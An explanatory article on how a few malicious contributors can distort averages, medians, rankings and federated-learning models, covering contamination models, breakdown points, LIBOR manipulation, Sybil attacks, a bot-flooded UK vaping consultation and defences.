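# How a few malicious contributors can distort aggregated and crowdsourced data, and how to defend against it

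## The basic terms of aggregation and attack

Many systems produce a result by combining a large number of separate entries. A shop averages its customers' ratings, a polling firm counts its respondents' answers, a website ranks restaurants by its visitors' votes, and a software company trains a text-prediction model on what millions of people type. The operators usually don't check who sent each entry or whether it is honest, because checking is expensive and individual errors tend to cancel out. The errors don't cancel out when somebody deliberately sends false entries that all push the result in the same direction. Computer scientists call this poisoning. Statisticians have studied much the same problem since the 1960s under the name contamination.

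Suppose a product has 100 ratings on a scale from one to five stars. Ninety-five come from real customers, of whom 43 gave five stars, 33 gave four, 14 gave three and 5 gave two, for an average of 4.20. The other five are one-star ratings from a competitor, which lower the average shown on the shop's page to 4.04.

A contributor is a person, account or device that sends an entry. The aggregate is the result computed from all the entries, here 4.04, though it can also be a ranking or a trained model. The contaminated share, α, is the fraction of entries that the attacker controls, here 5%. The honest spread is how much the honest entries differ from one another, usually measured by their standard deviation, σ, here about 0.88 stars.

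Real customers disagree, so the attacker's low ratings don't stand out. If all 95 customers had given four stars, five one-star ratings would look odd and the shop could drop them. A more careful competitor would give two stars each time, as five real customers did, and would still lower the average to 4.09.

### Two models of the attacker

The damage an attacker can do at a given α depends on what the attacker knows and can change. Most of the theory uses one of two assumptions about this.

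The older one is Huber's contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Each entry is drawn from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − α and from some other distribution Q with probability α, so the data as a whole follow (1 − α)P + αQ. The attacker may choose any Q, but must do so without seeing the honest entries and can only add to them.

In the strong contamination model, n contributors first send honest entries. The attacker then reads them all and replaces up to αn of them with anything. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, points out that this attacker has two extra powers, seeing the data before acting and deleting honest entries. In the ratings example, deleting honest entries lets the attacker do slightly more damage. Adding one-star ratings until they make up 5% of the total lowers an average of 4.20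 by 0.05 × 3.20 = 0.16 stars. Turning five five-star ratings out of 100 into one-star ratings lowers it by 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 stars.

Real attackers often fall between the two. Someone who posts fake reviews can read the honest ones first but cannot delete them, whereas an employee with access to the database can do both. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes several such intermediate attackers. It uses the strong model because any guarantee that holds against the strongest attacker also holds against the weaker ones.

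A method built for odd but honest data does not necessarily cope with malicious data. Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, prove that any estimator without internal randomness that withstands the strong attacker also copes with distributions that naturally produce extreme values. But some estimators that handle natural extremes very well break down against an attacker.

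In both models, collecting more data does not remove the error. Diakonikolas and Kane give the argument for honest entries that follow a bell curve. Two bell curves with slightly different centres overlap almost completely. If the truth is the left-hand curve, the attacker places false entries where the right-hand curve is higher, and if the truth is the right-hand curve, the attacker does the reverse. For a small enough gap between the centres, the two mixtures are identical, and no method can tell them apart, however many entries it has. At α = 5%, this leaves an unavoidable worst-case error of about 0.07σ, which is more than the ordinary sampling error of an average of honest entries once there are more than roughly 230 of them. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" for this reason, though the pessimism seems fair for a website with a million ratings,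 where sampling error is almost zero and α determines how wrong the result can be.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers only want to make the aggregate useless and don't care which direction it moves. For example, a saboteur might enter a sale price of ten billion in a survey of house prices. Distorting a plain average this way takes little effort, but people tend to notice.

The competitor with the one-star ratings, by contrast, wants to shift the result in a chosen direction. Such an attack can partly succeed, and its false entries have to look plausible. Genuine members of a group can do this as well as outsiders. Dietrich and List (2026), who study how committees and expert panels pool their judgments, note in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that strategic voting can manipulate many aggregation rules. A committee member who wants a larger grant than the others do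 can raise the average by naming an absurd sum. The same exaggeration doesn't change the median, because that member's figure was already above it.

An attacker may also want to flip a decision that depends on the aggregate, such as which candidate leads or which product a shop lists first. The attacker then only needs to move the aggregate past the point where the decision changes, which may take a very small shift. Suppose a product's honest ratings average 4.20 and a rival's average is 4.15. Two one-star ratings lower the first product's average to 4.13 and put the rival ahead.

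Polls work the same way. Suppose 1,000 respondents split 505 to 495. An attacker who can only add entries needs 11 to reverse the lead (505 to 506), which is an α of 1.1%. An attacker who can replace entries needs six (499 to 501), or 0.6%. In general, an attacker can overturn a lead of m votes with m + 1 additions or slightly more than m/2 replacements. In either case the trailing candidate's share rises by about half a percentage point, well inside the sampling error of a poll of that size, so the published figure would not arouse suspicion. In a bigger poll with the same percentage lead, the attacker needs more entries but not a larger share of the total.

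### The breakdown point, and why it is not enough

The usual measure of a rule's resistance to attack is its breakdown point, the smallest share of entries an attacker must corrupt to push the aggregate arbitrarily far. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines it for a finite set of n entries as k/n, where k is the smallest number of entries whose alteration can move the result without limit. The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, because a single entry can move it any distance if that entry is large enough. The median has a breakdown point of about one half.

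One half is also the upper limit for any rule under which adding a constant to every entry adds the same constant to the result. Davies and Gather illustrate why with the numbers 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, followed by the same three with a large amount λ added to each. The two halves are spaced identically, so it is impossible to tell from the data which half is honest, and every such rule must fail as λ grows.

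The definition doesn't work well when entries have a fixed range. An average of star ratings always stays between one and five, so nobody can push it arbitrarily far, and in the strict sense it never breaks down. Yet five ratings out of 100 lowered it by 0.16 stars. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) deals with the same problem for correlations, which always lie between −1 and 1, by defining breakdown as the smallest contaminated share that can give two perfectly correlated variables a negative correlation.

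A more serious problem is that a rule can move by a harmful amount while still far from breaking down. Suppose 49 of the 95 honest customers gave five stars and 46 gave four, so the median rating is five. The competitor's five one-star ratings lower the median to four, even though the contaminated share is only a tenth of the median's breakdown point. The mean, which has a far worse breakdown point, falls only from 4.52 to 4.34. The median resists extreme values well, but when the honest entries split near the middle, a few extra entries on one side can shift it from one group's value to the other's.

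The maxbias curve gives a fuller description by showing the worst possible shift at every value of α. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) defines the breakdown point as the place where this curve becomes infinite, so quoting only the breakdown point omits the curve before it. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) develops a version for a finite set of entries, in which the user sets a threshold and asks how few altered entries could push the result past it. It also describes earlier work on the smallest contaminated share that can nullify a statistical test, which is another case of the flipped decision. These seem to be better questions for most people who rely on an aggregate, because a shift in a poll or product rating does harm long before it becomes infinite.

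Moderate false entries often do the most damage. The 2014 regression study moved a cluster of outliers around a fitted line and found appreciable bias only when they lay at an intermediate distance. A robust method easily discounts very distant entries, and very close ones have little effect. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) warns against treating a high breakdown point as an end in itself. Huber considers it as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to use a procedure with one below 5% without thought.

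### Where the ideas came from

The case for the median as a guard against extremists goes back at least to the English statistician Francis Galton, who wrote to *Nature* about it in February and March 1907. Galton asked how a jury should settle on damages, or a committee on a grant, when each member has a different sum in mind. He complained that averaging gives voting power to "cranks" in proportion to "their crankiness" (quoted by his biographer Karl Pearson in *Statistical Investigations*). He preferred the middlemost estimate, because a majority would vote down any other as too high or too low. A week after the first letter, he published an article on 787 guesses at the dressed weight of an ox, from a competition at a show in Plymouth. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, used the original worksheets to correct some of the published figures. The ox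 weighed 1,197 lb, the median guess was 1,208 lb, and the mean was exactly 1,197 lb. The mean did better with honest contributors, but one extra card reading a million pounds would have raised it by nearly 1,270 lb, while shifting the median by only half a place in the ranked list. Galton (1907), in *Ballot Box*, made the same point about removing one value. He also thought the sixpenny entry fee had kept jokers out of the data.

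Robust statistics became a field in the 1960s. By Huber's account, the American statistician John Tukey was apparently the first to see, in 1960, how badly some standard methods react when data depart from their assumptions too slightly for anyone to notice. Tukey reasoned that people will detect gross errors anyway, so the practical worry is errors that are barely detectable. Huber's 1964 paper, reprinted as *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1992), turned this into a theory. It treats normal data with a contaminated part and derives estimators, intermediate between the mean and the median, that are the most robust in a precise sense. Frank Hampel added the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis. According to *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Hampel meant it as a companion to the influence function. The influence function describes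 the effect of a very small amount of contamination, and the breakdown point describes how much contamination a rule can take before it fails altogether. David Donoho and Huber gave the finite-sample version, which counts entries, in 1983.

In computer science, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, though some are traitors who may tell different colleagues different things. The generals stand for computers in a network and the traitors for faulty machines. If messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only when they make up more than two thirds of the total. Three generals therefore cannot cope with even one traitor. If the commander orders a lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat, the first lieutenant cannot tell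 which of them is lying. "Byzantine" is now the standard word for a participant that may send anything, through malice or malfunction. The two-thirds requirement does not carry over directly to ratings or polls, where an honest majority can be enough because a single trusted collector receives every entry and nobody can tell different people different things.

### Federated learning

Both lines of work meet in federated learning, a way of training one shared model without gathering the training data in one place, which researchers at Google introduced in 2016. A central server sends the current model, a long list of numbers, to a sample of clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client briefly trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, the vector of changes it proposes. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, applies the average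 to the model and begins another round. Keeping the data with the clients protects their privacy to some extent, but it also prevents the server from checking an update against the data behind it. The breakdown point is that of a mean, so one Byzantine client can move the model arbitrarily far unless the server limits the size of updates. Smaller distortions are harder to catch here than among star ratings, because an update may have millions of components. As Diakonikolas and Kane explain, false entries with that many components can move the average a long way even though none of them looks out of place by itself.

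## How far a few entries can move a mean, a median and a trimmed mean

### The mean

Suppose the honest entries average μ, and an attacker adds entries of value z until they make up a share α of the total. The new mean is (1 − α)μ + αz, so the attack has moved it by

α(z − μ),

which is the contaminated share times the distance between the false value and the honest mean. If the false entries differ from one another, z stands for their average.

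A bounded scale limits how far false ratings can move the mean. If 95 honest ratings on a one-to-five-star scale average 3.0, adding five false five-star ratings raises the average by 0.05 × (5 − 3) = 0.1, to 3.1, which is the most that five added ratings can do. Raising it by half a star would require 25% of all ratings to be false, or about 32 on top of the 95 honest ones. With the same share of false ratings, rivals can lower a well-rated product's average more than its maker can raise it. If the honest average is 4.5, a 5% share of false ratings can add at most 0.025 stars but can subtract up to 0.175.

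On an unbounded scale, a single entry can move the mean by any amount. Suppose 999 people with an average income of £40,000 answer a survey, and one more person enters a billion pounds. Here α is only 0.1%, yet the mean rises to about £1.04 million. Somebody would notice that, but a careful attacker can choose a target and solve for z. Raising the average by £1,000 takes a single entry of £1.04 million, which is a believable income. The collector can limit this by counting every income above £200,000 as £200,000. Then no single entry can raise the mean by more than about £160, but the survey also understates high incomes that are reported honestly.

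### The median

To push a median up, the attacker only has to put every false entry above it. Honest entries make up 1 − α of the total. If the new median lies above a fraction F of the honest entries, it lies above a fraction (1 − α)F of all entries, and by definition this must equal one half. So

F = 1 / (2(1 − α)).

A few false high entries move the median to a slightly higher quantile of the honest entries. With 95 honest entries and five false ones, the median moves from the 48th honest entry to halfway between the 50th and the 51st. The shift is the same whether the false entries are just above the 51st honest entry or a million times higher.

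How far the median moves in pounds or stars depends on how closely the honest entries are packed around the middle. For normal data, the largest shift is about 0.07σ at α = 5%, 0.14σ at 10%, 0.32σ at 20% and 0.97σ at 40%, so it grows roughly in proportion to α at first and then faster. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives the error near α = one half as order σ√log(1/(1 − 2α)). This rises without limit but slowly, and at α = 49% the shift is only about 2.1σ.

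These figures are for an attacker who adds entries. An attacker who can choose which honest entries to replace will swap low ones for high ones, which moves the median to the ½ + α quantile of the honest entries. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022), a study of programs that learn by trial and error from corrupted feedback, gives the bounds for both attacks. For normal data, replacement shifts the median by 0.13σ at α = 5% and 0.25σ at 10%, nearly twice as much as addition.

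The mean can be safer than the median when something outside the attacker's control, such as a narrow rating scale, keeps false entries close to the honest mean. For normal data and small α, false entries can shift the median by at most about 1.25ασ. They shift the mean by α times their distance from the honest mean, which is a smaller shift whenever that distance is less than 1.25σ.

As in the earlier ratings example, a few entries can move the median from one group of honest entries to another, and the damage grows with the gap between the groups. Suppose a town asks 100 residents how much to spend on a library, and 50 say £1 million while 50 say £9 million. The mean and the median are both £5 million, since the median of an even number of entries is by convention halfway between the middle two. One more entry of £9 million moves the median to £9 million but the mean by only about £40,000.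 An extra entry of £1 million would instead move each as far the other way. Opinions on divisive questions are often split something like this, so it seems worth plotting the entries before trusting their median.

A median can also be the wrong quantity to use. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, a textbook chapter, points out that the median is a good estimate of the mean for symmetric data but not, in general, for skewed data. A government that wants to predict income tax receipts needs to know roughly the mean income, which is usually well above the median.

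### The trimmed mean, and how banks could move LIBOR

The trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, removes a fixed fraction of the entries at each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. If that fraction is at least α, any false entry that remains lies within the range of the honest entries. But a removed entry still affects the average, because an honest entry at the same end of the list, which the rule would otherwise have removed, stays in.

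The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) is the best-documented example. Financial contracts worth more than $300 trillion depended on it in 2013, according to *LIBOR* (Hou and Skeie, 2014). Each working day, a panel of large banks stated the rates at which they could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. They did not have to back their figures with actual loans. The calculation agent dropped roughly the top and bottom quarter of the submissions and averaged the rest. It dropped one submission from each end for a panel of six or seven banks, two for eight to ten, three for 11 to 14, and four for 15 to 18, according to *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012). The calculation for Euribor, a similar rate for the euro, dropped about 15% of submissions at each end, or six at each end out of 43.

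Eisl and colleagues call it a common misconception that a single bank could not move such a rate. Their counterexample is the three-month Australian dollar rate for 29 June 2012, when the seven submissions were 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03%. Without the lowest and highest, the average is 4.004%. If the bank at 3.90 had submitted 4.03 instead, the rule would have discarded one 4.03 and kept the other, and it would have discarded 3.99 as the new lowest. The average would have risen to 4.012%, an increase of 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A submission of 10% would have had the same effect, so the bank had no reason to submit a figure that looked odd. The median would have moved slightly more that day, from 4.00 to 4.01%.

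Eisl and colleagues repeated this exercise for each day from January 2005 to June 2012, except a few with faulty data. They started with the actual submissions, raised the lowest one, two or three to the level of the highest, and recalculated the rate under several rules. The average changes, in basis points, were as follows.

| Rate and panel | Banks colluding | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
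|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR (7 or 8 banks) | 1 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| | 2 | 2.47 | 2.42 | 2.13 |
| | 3 | 3.28 | 3.47 | 3.82 |
| US dollar LIBOR (16 to 18 banks) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| | 2 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| | 3 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Euribor (37 banks or more) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| | 2 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

These shifts are small, but very large positions depended on them. Eisl and colleagues cite Deutsche Bank's calculation that in September 2008 it stood to gain or lose €68 million for each basis point. The 0.45 basis points that one bank could add to the dollar rate would then be worth about €30 million.

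In the two larger panels, the median did clearly better than the trimmed mean. In the Australian panel, with three banks colluding, the trimmed mean did better than the median, and the plain mean did best. Three banks out of seven or eight is an α of about 40%, close to the median's breakdown point. In a panel of seven, moving the three lowest submissions to the top makes the highest honest submission the median. Panel size seems to matter at least as much as the aggregation rule. Under attack by one bank, a plain mean of the Euribor submissions would have moved less than the trimmed mean of the dollar panel did, even though the Euribor submissions were more spread out on average.

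Colluders can also move the result further when the honest entries are more spread out. Before July 2007, three colluding banks could have moved the dollar rate by an average of 0.16 basis points. From then until June 2012, during and after the financial crisis, banks' borrowing costs differed far more, and three colluding banks could have moved the rate by an average of 2.15 basis points.

The table shows how far manipulation could have moved the rate, and on most days real manipulation probably moved it less. The bank with the lowest submission does not always want a higher rate. Some submissions the study treats as honest may also have been false. According to Hou and Skeie, four banks (Barclays, UBS, RBS and Rabobank) paid settlements of more than $3.5 billion in total. Traders had asked their colleagues for particular submissions, and banks had also understated their borrowing costs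 during the crisis to look sound. Investigators learned this mainly from internal messages. The submissions alone were weak evidence, because honest banks also moved up and down the ranking from day to day.

Barclays said in its defence that its submissions had often been among the highest and so had been left out of the average. Hou and Skeie reply that a bank can understate its costs and still submit one of the highest figures. That is true, but on those days the understatement would not have changed the rate, because the honest figure would have been even higher and the rule would have dropped it too. A false entry moves a trimmed mean only if it or the honest entry it replaces lies inside the range that the rule keeps, or if the two lie on opposite sides of that range.

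Eisl and colleagues recommended larger panels and a median. They also tested a rule that trims the submissions and publishes one of the rest at random. Attackers had about the same average effect under this rule as under the trimmed mean, but the outcome was less predictable. The journal version, *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor* (2017), again concludes that alternative rules could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation. Larger panels and a median don't help much if enough banks cooperate. The University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) reports research showing that whole groups of major banks could have colluded, which most observers had thought impossible, and that the rates remained open to collusion after the reforms.

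Outside banking, the main difficulty with trimming is choosing how much to trim. If α exceeds the trimmed fraction, some false entries stay in the average and can move it any distance. If the trimmed fraction is very large, the result is close to a median and has the median's drawbacks. A collector who knows how spread out the honest entries should be can keep trimming until the remaining entries are no more spread out than that. According to an exercise in *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, a collector who knows neither α nor σ cannot always reach the best possible accuracy, even with unlimited data.

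### Why deleting outliers is not enough

Many people clean data by deleting every entry more than three standard deviations from the mean. This method is much easier to defeat than trimming, because false entries shift the cutoff by pulling the mean towards themselves and inflating the standard deviation.

The rule can't delete anything from a group of fewer than 11 entries, because its limit is three standard deviations from the mean and no entry among n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations away, however extreme it is. For seven entries the maximum is 2.27, so the rule would have kept a rate of 1,000% submitted by one of the seven banks.

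In a large group, a few false entries can keep one another from being detected, which statisticians call masking. Suppose a share α of the entries are identical and lie at a distance D from the honest mean. The overall mean moves by αD, which leaves the false entries (1 − α)D away from it. If the honest entries have variance σ², the overall variance is (1 − α)σ² + α(1 − α)D². As D grows, the false entries' distance from the overall mean, measured in standard deviations, approaches but never exceeds √((1 − α)/α), which is three when α = 10%. An attacker with a tenth of the entries can therefore put them all at the same point, at any distance, and a rule that deletes entries more than three standard deviations from the mean will delete none of them.

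An attacker with a smaller share has to stay inside the limit. At α = 5%, the same formulas give a maximum distance of 4.2σ, which shifts the mean by 0.21σ, three times the worst shift of the median.

A better version of the rule measures distances from the median and estimates the spread with a measure that extreme entries can't inflate, such as the interquartile range. This is the distance between the values one quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list, which is about 1.35σ for normal data. The new rule prevents masking as long as α is fairly small, but false entries just inside the limit still pass. With α at 5%, false entries at slightly under 3σ shift the mean by about 0.15σ, and nothing about any one of them proves that it is false.

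### Huber's estimator and the median of means

Huber's 1964 estimator limits the effect of distant entries without deleting them. The mean is the point at which the distances to the entries above and below it have equal totals. Huber's estimator balances the same distances after capping each one at kσ, where σ measures the spread of the entries. A very large k gives the mean, and a k close to zero gives the median. A common choice is k = 1.345. The collector has to estimate σ, preferably from a measure that is hard to inflate, such as the interquartile range, because an attacker who inflates the estimate also raises the cap.

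All these rules are less precise than the mean when every entry is honest and the data are normal. Martin and Zamar (1993), in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*, give the median's efficiency as 2/π, or about 64%. A median therefore needs about 57% more entries than a mean for the same precision. The table below shows this loss of precision alongside the largest shift, in units of σ, that an attacker can cause by adding false entries to a large set of normal data. The column for Huber's estimator assumes that σ is known.

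| Contaminated share α | Mean, false entries at 3σ | Huber's estimator, k = 1.345 | Mean after trimming 25% at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 1.25 | no limit | 0.97 |
| Extra honest data needed | none | 5% | 20% | 57% |

For α up to about 10%, Huber's estimator and the trimmed mean give most of the median's protection with a much smaller increase in standard error. But that increase matters little in a large data set. With 1,000 honest entries, the standard error is 0.032σ for the mean and 0.040σ for the median, and the difference of 0.008σ is small compared with the error that even a 5% share of false entries can cause in a mean. With 20 entries and little reason to suspect an attack, the mean or Huber's estimator would often be a better choice than the median.

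The median of means is popular in machine learning. As *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) describes it, the method splits the n entries at random into equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages. An attacker who controls a fraction α of the entries can spoil at most αn blocks, so there must be more than 2αn blocks for most to be free of false entries. For 10,000 entries and an α of 1%, this means more than 200 blocks. Averages of skewed data are less skewed than the data, so their median lies closer to the true mean than a plain median does.

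However, a small share of false entries can spoil a large share of the blocks. If the 10,000 entries in the same example are split into 250 blocks of 40, and each of the 100 false entries lands in a different block, the attacker spoils 40% of the blocks. The averages of the unspoiled blocks have a standard deviation of σ/√40, or 0.16σ, so for normal data the result can move by about 0.97 × 0.16σ = 0.15σ. A plain median of all 10,000 entries would move by 0.013σ.

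Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, make this criticism in general terms, stating that the error stays of order √α even when the data are normal. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that the method can achieve an error of order α for normal and some other symmetric data. The two results are compatible because the error depends on the size of the blocks, and with one entry per block the method is the median.

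### The limits that no rule can beat

For normal data, no rule has a smaller worst-case error than the median. The attack with two overlapping bell curves, described earlier, works as long as half the gap between the curves is no more than the distance from the honest centre to the honest quantile 1/(2(1 − α)). Any rule must then be wrong by at least half the gap in one of the two cases. At its largest, half the gap equals the worst shift of the median, which is proportional to ασ for small α.

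Real data are often less well behaved. If the collector knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ, the limit rises to order √α·σ. For example, suppose 99% of survey respondents report giving nothing to charity last year, and 1% report giving £10,000. The true average is £100 if the large gifts are genuine and zero if an attacker invented them. The data are the same in both cases, so every rule must be wrong by at least £50 in one of them. If the gifts are genuine, the standard deviation is about £995, so the £100 gap between the two averages is about a tenth of σ, or √0.01 × σ. A trimmed mean or a median gives zero in both cases, and a plain mean gives £100.

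*Introduction to Robust Statistics* also gives the limits between these two. If the collector can bound the average k-th power of an entry's distance from the mean, the limit is of order α^(1 − 1/k), which is the square root of α when k = 2 and approaches α as k increases. If the collector can assume nothing about the honest entries, the error has no limit. The chapter gives a matching guarantee for trimming. If the collector trims slightly more than α at each end and has enough data, the error is at most the amount by which removing a little over 2α of the honest data could change their mean. Trimming therefore works well when no small group of honest entries contributes much to the average, but badly for charitable gifts, insurance claims or wealth.

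Several rules reach the √α limit up to a constant factor. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) proves this for a variant of the trimmed mean, and de Juan and Mazuelas prove it for the median of means. Since the remaining constants are modest, most of the room for improvement is in α itself. For normal data, halving the contaminated share halves the unavoidable error. When only the variance is bounded, the collector has to cut the share to a quarter to get the same benefit. (When each entry has many coordinates, it is also harder to find a practical rule that reaches these limits.)

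### Who gains by exaggerating

So far the honest entries have stayed fixed, but the choice of rule also affects what people submit. Suppose five committee members want to spend 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand pounds, and the committee adopts the average of their figures. Honest figures give 30. The member who wants 50 can get exactly that by naming 150. If the committee allows only figures from 0 to 100, the others can still exaggerate too. In one stable outcome, where no member can do better by changing their own figure, the three who want least name 0 and the other two name 100. The average is then 40, so the exaggerations have not cancelled out, and the figures no longer show what anybody wanted.

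With a median, as in the committee grant example, a member who wants more than 30 gains nothing by naming 150. The result stays at 30, and naming less than 30 would only move it further from what the member wants. The same argument applies in reverse to members who want less than 30, and the member at the median already gets the result they want.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules for combining people's values leave nobody able to gain by lying. His theorem assumes that each person has one favourite value and likes other values less the further they lie from it on either side, which economists call single-peaked preferences. It covers rules that ask people only for their favourite value and treat everyone alike. The rules that qualify are exactly the medians of the n submitted values together with n + 1 fixed values, some of which may be infinite, that the organiser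 chooses in advance. The mean is not one of these rules. Placing half of the fixed values at minus infinity and half at plus infinity gives the ordinary median for an odd number of people, and placing more of them at one end gives a higher or lower quantile.

The result fails when preferences have more than one peak. A member might want to spend 50 on a proper building, but would rather spend very little than waste 30 on an inadequate one. That member can name 0, which lowers the median from 30 to 20 and leaves them better off.

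A more common problem is that the theorem concerns what people want, whereas most surveys and benchmarks ask what people know. A median removes the incentive to exaggerate one's wishes, but it doesn't make people report facts against their own interest. A bank with an honest borrowing cost of 3.90% may hold contracts that pay more when LIBOR is higher. It then wants a rate well above its true cost, and under a median it still has no reason to report that cost. In the Australian example, submitting 4.03% would have raised even a median.

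The theorem also assumes a fixed number of people with one entry each. The committee member who wants 50 gains nothing by naming 150, but entering 50 three times would raise the median to 40, and entering it five times would raise it to 50.

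## How one attacker becomes many contributors

On a website that lets anyone open an account, one person can often enter the same figure five times without being noticed, which a committee member could not do. The attacker's share of the entries, α, then depends on how many accounts they open. To reach a share α alongside n honest entries, an attacker has to add nα/(1 − α) false ones. Against 1,000 honest contributors, 5% takes 53 accounts and 40% takes 667. If an account costs £1 to set up, spending £53 can move the median of normally distributed data by 0.07σ, and spending £667 can move it by 0.97σ. A robust rule guarantees a small error only while α stays small, and on an open website the main limit on α is the price of an account.

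### Douceur's argument

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed how hard it is, without a central authority, to keep one attacker from creating many identities. The title refers to the pseudonymous patient in a 1973 book about multiple personalities. Accounts or devices that look independent but belong to one attacker are now called Sybil identities.

If no trusted authority verifies identities on a network, a computer can only check that the participants contacting it are separate by giving each one a task that uses computing time, storage or bandwidth. This test assumes that one party can't do the work of many. But the task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with 50 times that computer's power can pass the test 50 times under 50 names.

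The tests also have to be simultaneous. If the computer tests newcomers one after another, even a weak machine can pass under any number of names in turn. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker with three accepted identities can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concludes that the attack is always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

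A shop or a government is a central authority and could demand proof of identity from everyone. If it doesn't, it is in much the same position as the computer in Douceur's argument. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers by proposed remedy, and about half either recommended certifying identities or offered no solution.

### A consultation with more bots than people

In October 2023 the UK government opened a public consultation on smoking and youth vaping. According to its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the consultation received 118,756 responses, and officials judged that automated programs had sent 90,835 of them. That is an α of 76%, and no aggregation rule is reliable when most entries are false. Officials removed those 90,835 responses and analysed the other 27,921.

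The public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the episode in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, using the published reports and a freedom of information request. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) summarises their findings, and the news site Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives more detail. All but two of the removed responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Counting every response would have made it appear that 81.3% of respondents opposed restrictions, when 79.6% of the valid responses supported them.

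The attacker sent far more false responses than needed. Supporters of restrictions led opponents by roughly 17,000 valid responses, so about 17,000 false ones (an α of just under 40%) would have erased the lead.

The bots were also poorly disguised. The UK government reports that their data didn't fit the route a person would have taken through the form. Many responses were duplicates, and they arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses. But the health department has not disclosed its exact method and refused requests for the full data, so Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification. They also could not establish who sent the responses. *The Guardian* called the senders AI bots, but a short script would have been enough to tick the same few boxes 90,000 times, and as Bot Mutiny points out, the study does not identify the technology.

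Ireland ran a vaping consultation at about the same time and received 15,821 responses. Its health department collected no identifying information and told The Irish Times that it therefore could not identify any response as fraudulent (*Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, Government told*, 2024). It accepted respondents' word that they lived in Ireland. Nobody can tell what α was in that consultation, and the lack of detected fraud is not evidence that it was low.

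### Ninety-nine phones in a cart

Sybil identities can also be physical devices. Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the movement of phones. In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart of 99 second-hand smartphones, all running Google Maps. He pulled it along almost empty streets, and the map showed a traffic jam.

The phones were real, so they would all have passed a test for genuine devices. They were a negligible share of the phones Google Maps uses worldwide, but on an empty street they supplied nearly all of the data. An attacker only needs a large share of the entries that go into the targeted number. The figure for one street, or the rating of one small restaurant, may therefore be vulnerable even when a national average is safe.

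### What fake and hijacked contributors cost

An attacker can invent contributors or take over real ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the two in simulations of federated learning. It assumes that an attacker can buy control of a hacked device for $1, but that only one device in 100 runs the target application and holds real data. Under these assumptions, a fake client costs $1 and a hijacked one costs $100.

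One task was to recognise handwritten characters from 3,400 clients, and the server shrank any update longer than a fixed limit (norm bounding). The other was to classify small photographs from 1,000 clients, and the server kept only updates that were close to one another (Multi-Krum). Without an attack, accuracy was about 87% on the first task and 83% on the second.

| Task and rule | Share α | Attacker's clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
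|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, norm bounding | 5% | 179 fake | $179 | 1.4 |
| | 5% | 170 hijacked | $17,000 | 3.0 |
| | 10% | 378 fake | $378 | 3.7 |
| Photographs, Multi-Krum | 10% | 112 fake | $112 | 1.3 |
| | 10% | 1 hijacked, 110 fake | $111 | 35.2 |
| | 10% | 5 hijacked, 106 fake | $500 | 47.8 |
| | 10% | 100 hijacked | $10,000 | 49.3 |

On the handwriting task, hijacked clients did about twice as much damage as fake ones at the same α but cost 95 times as much. An attacker who could add any number of fake clients would do better to buy 378 of them, which did more damage than the 170 hijacked ones at about a fiftieth of the cost.

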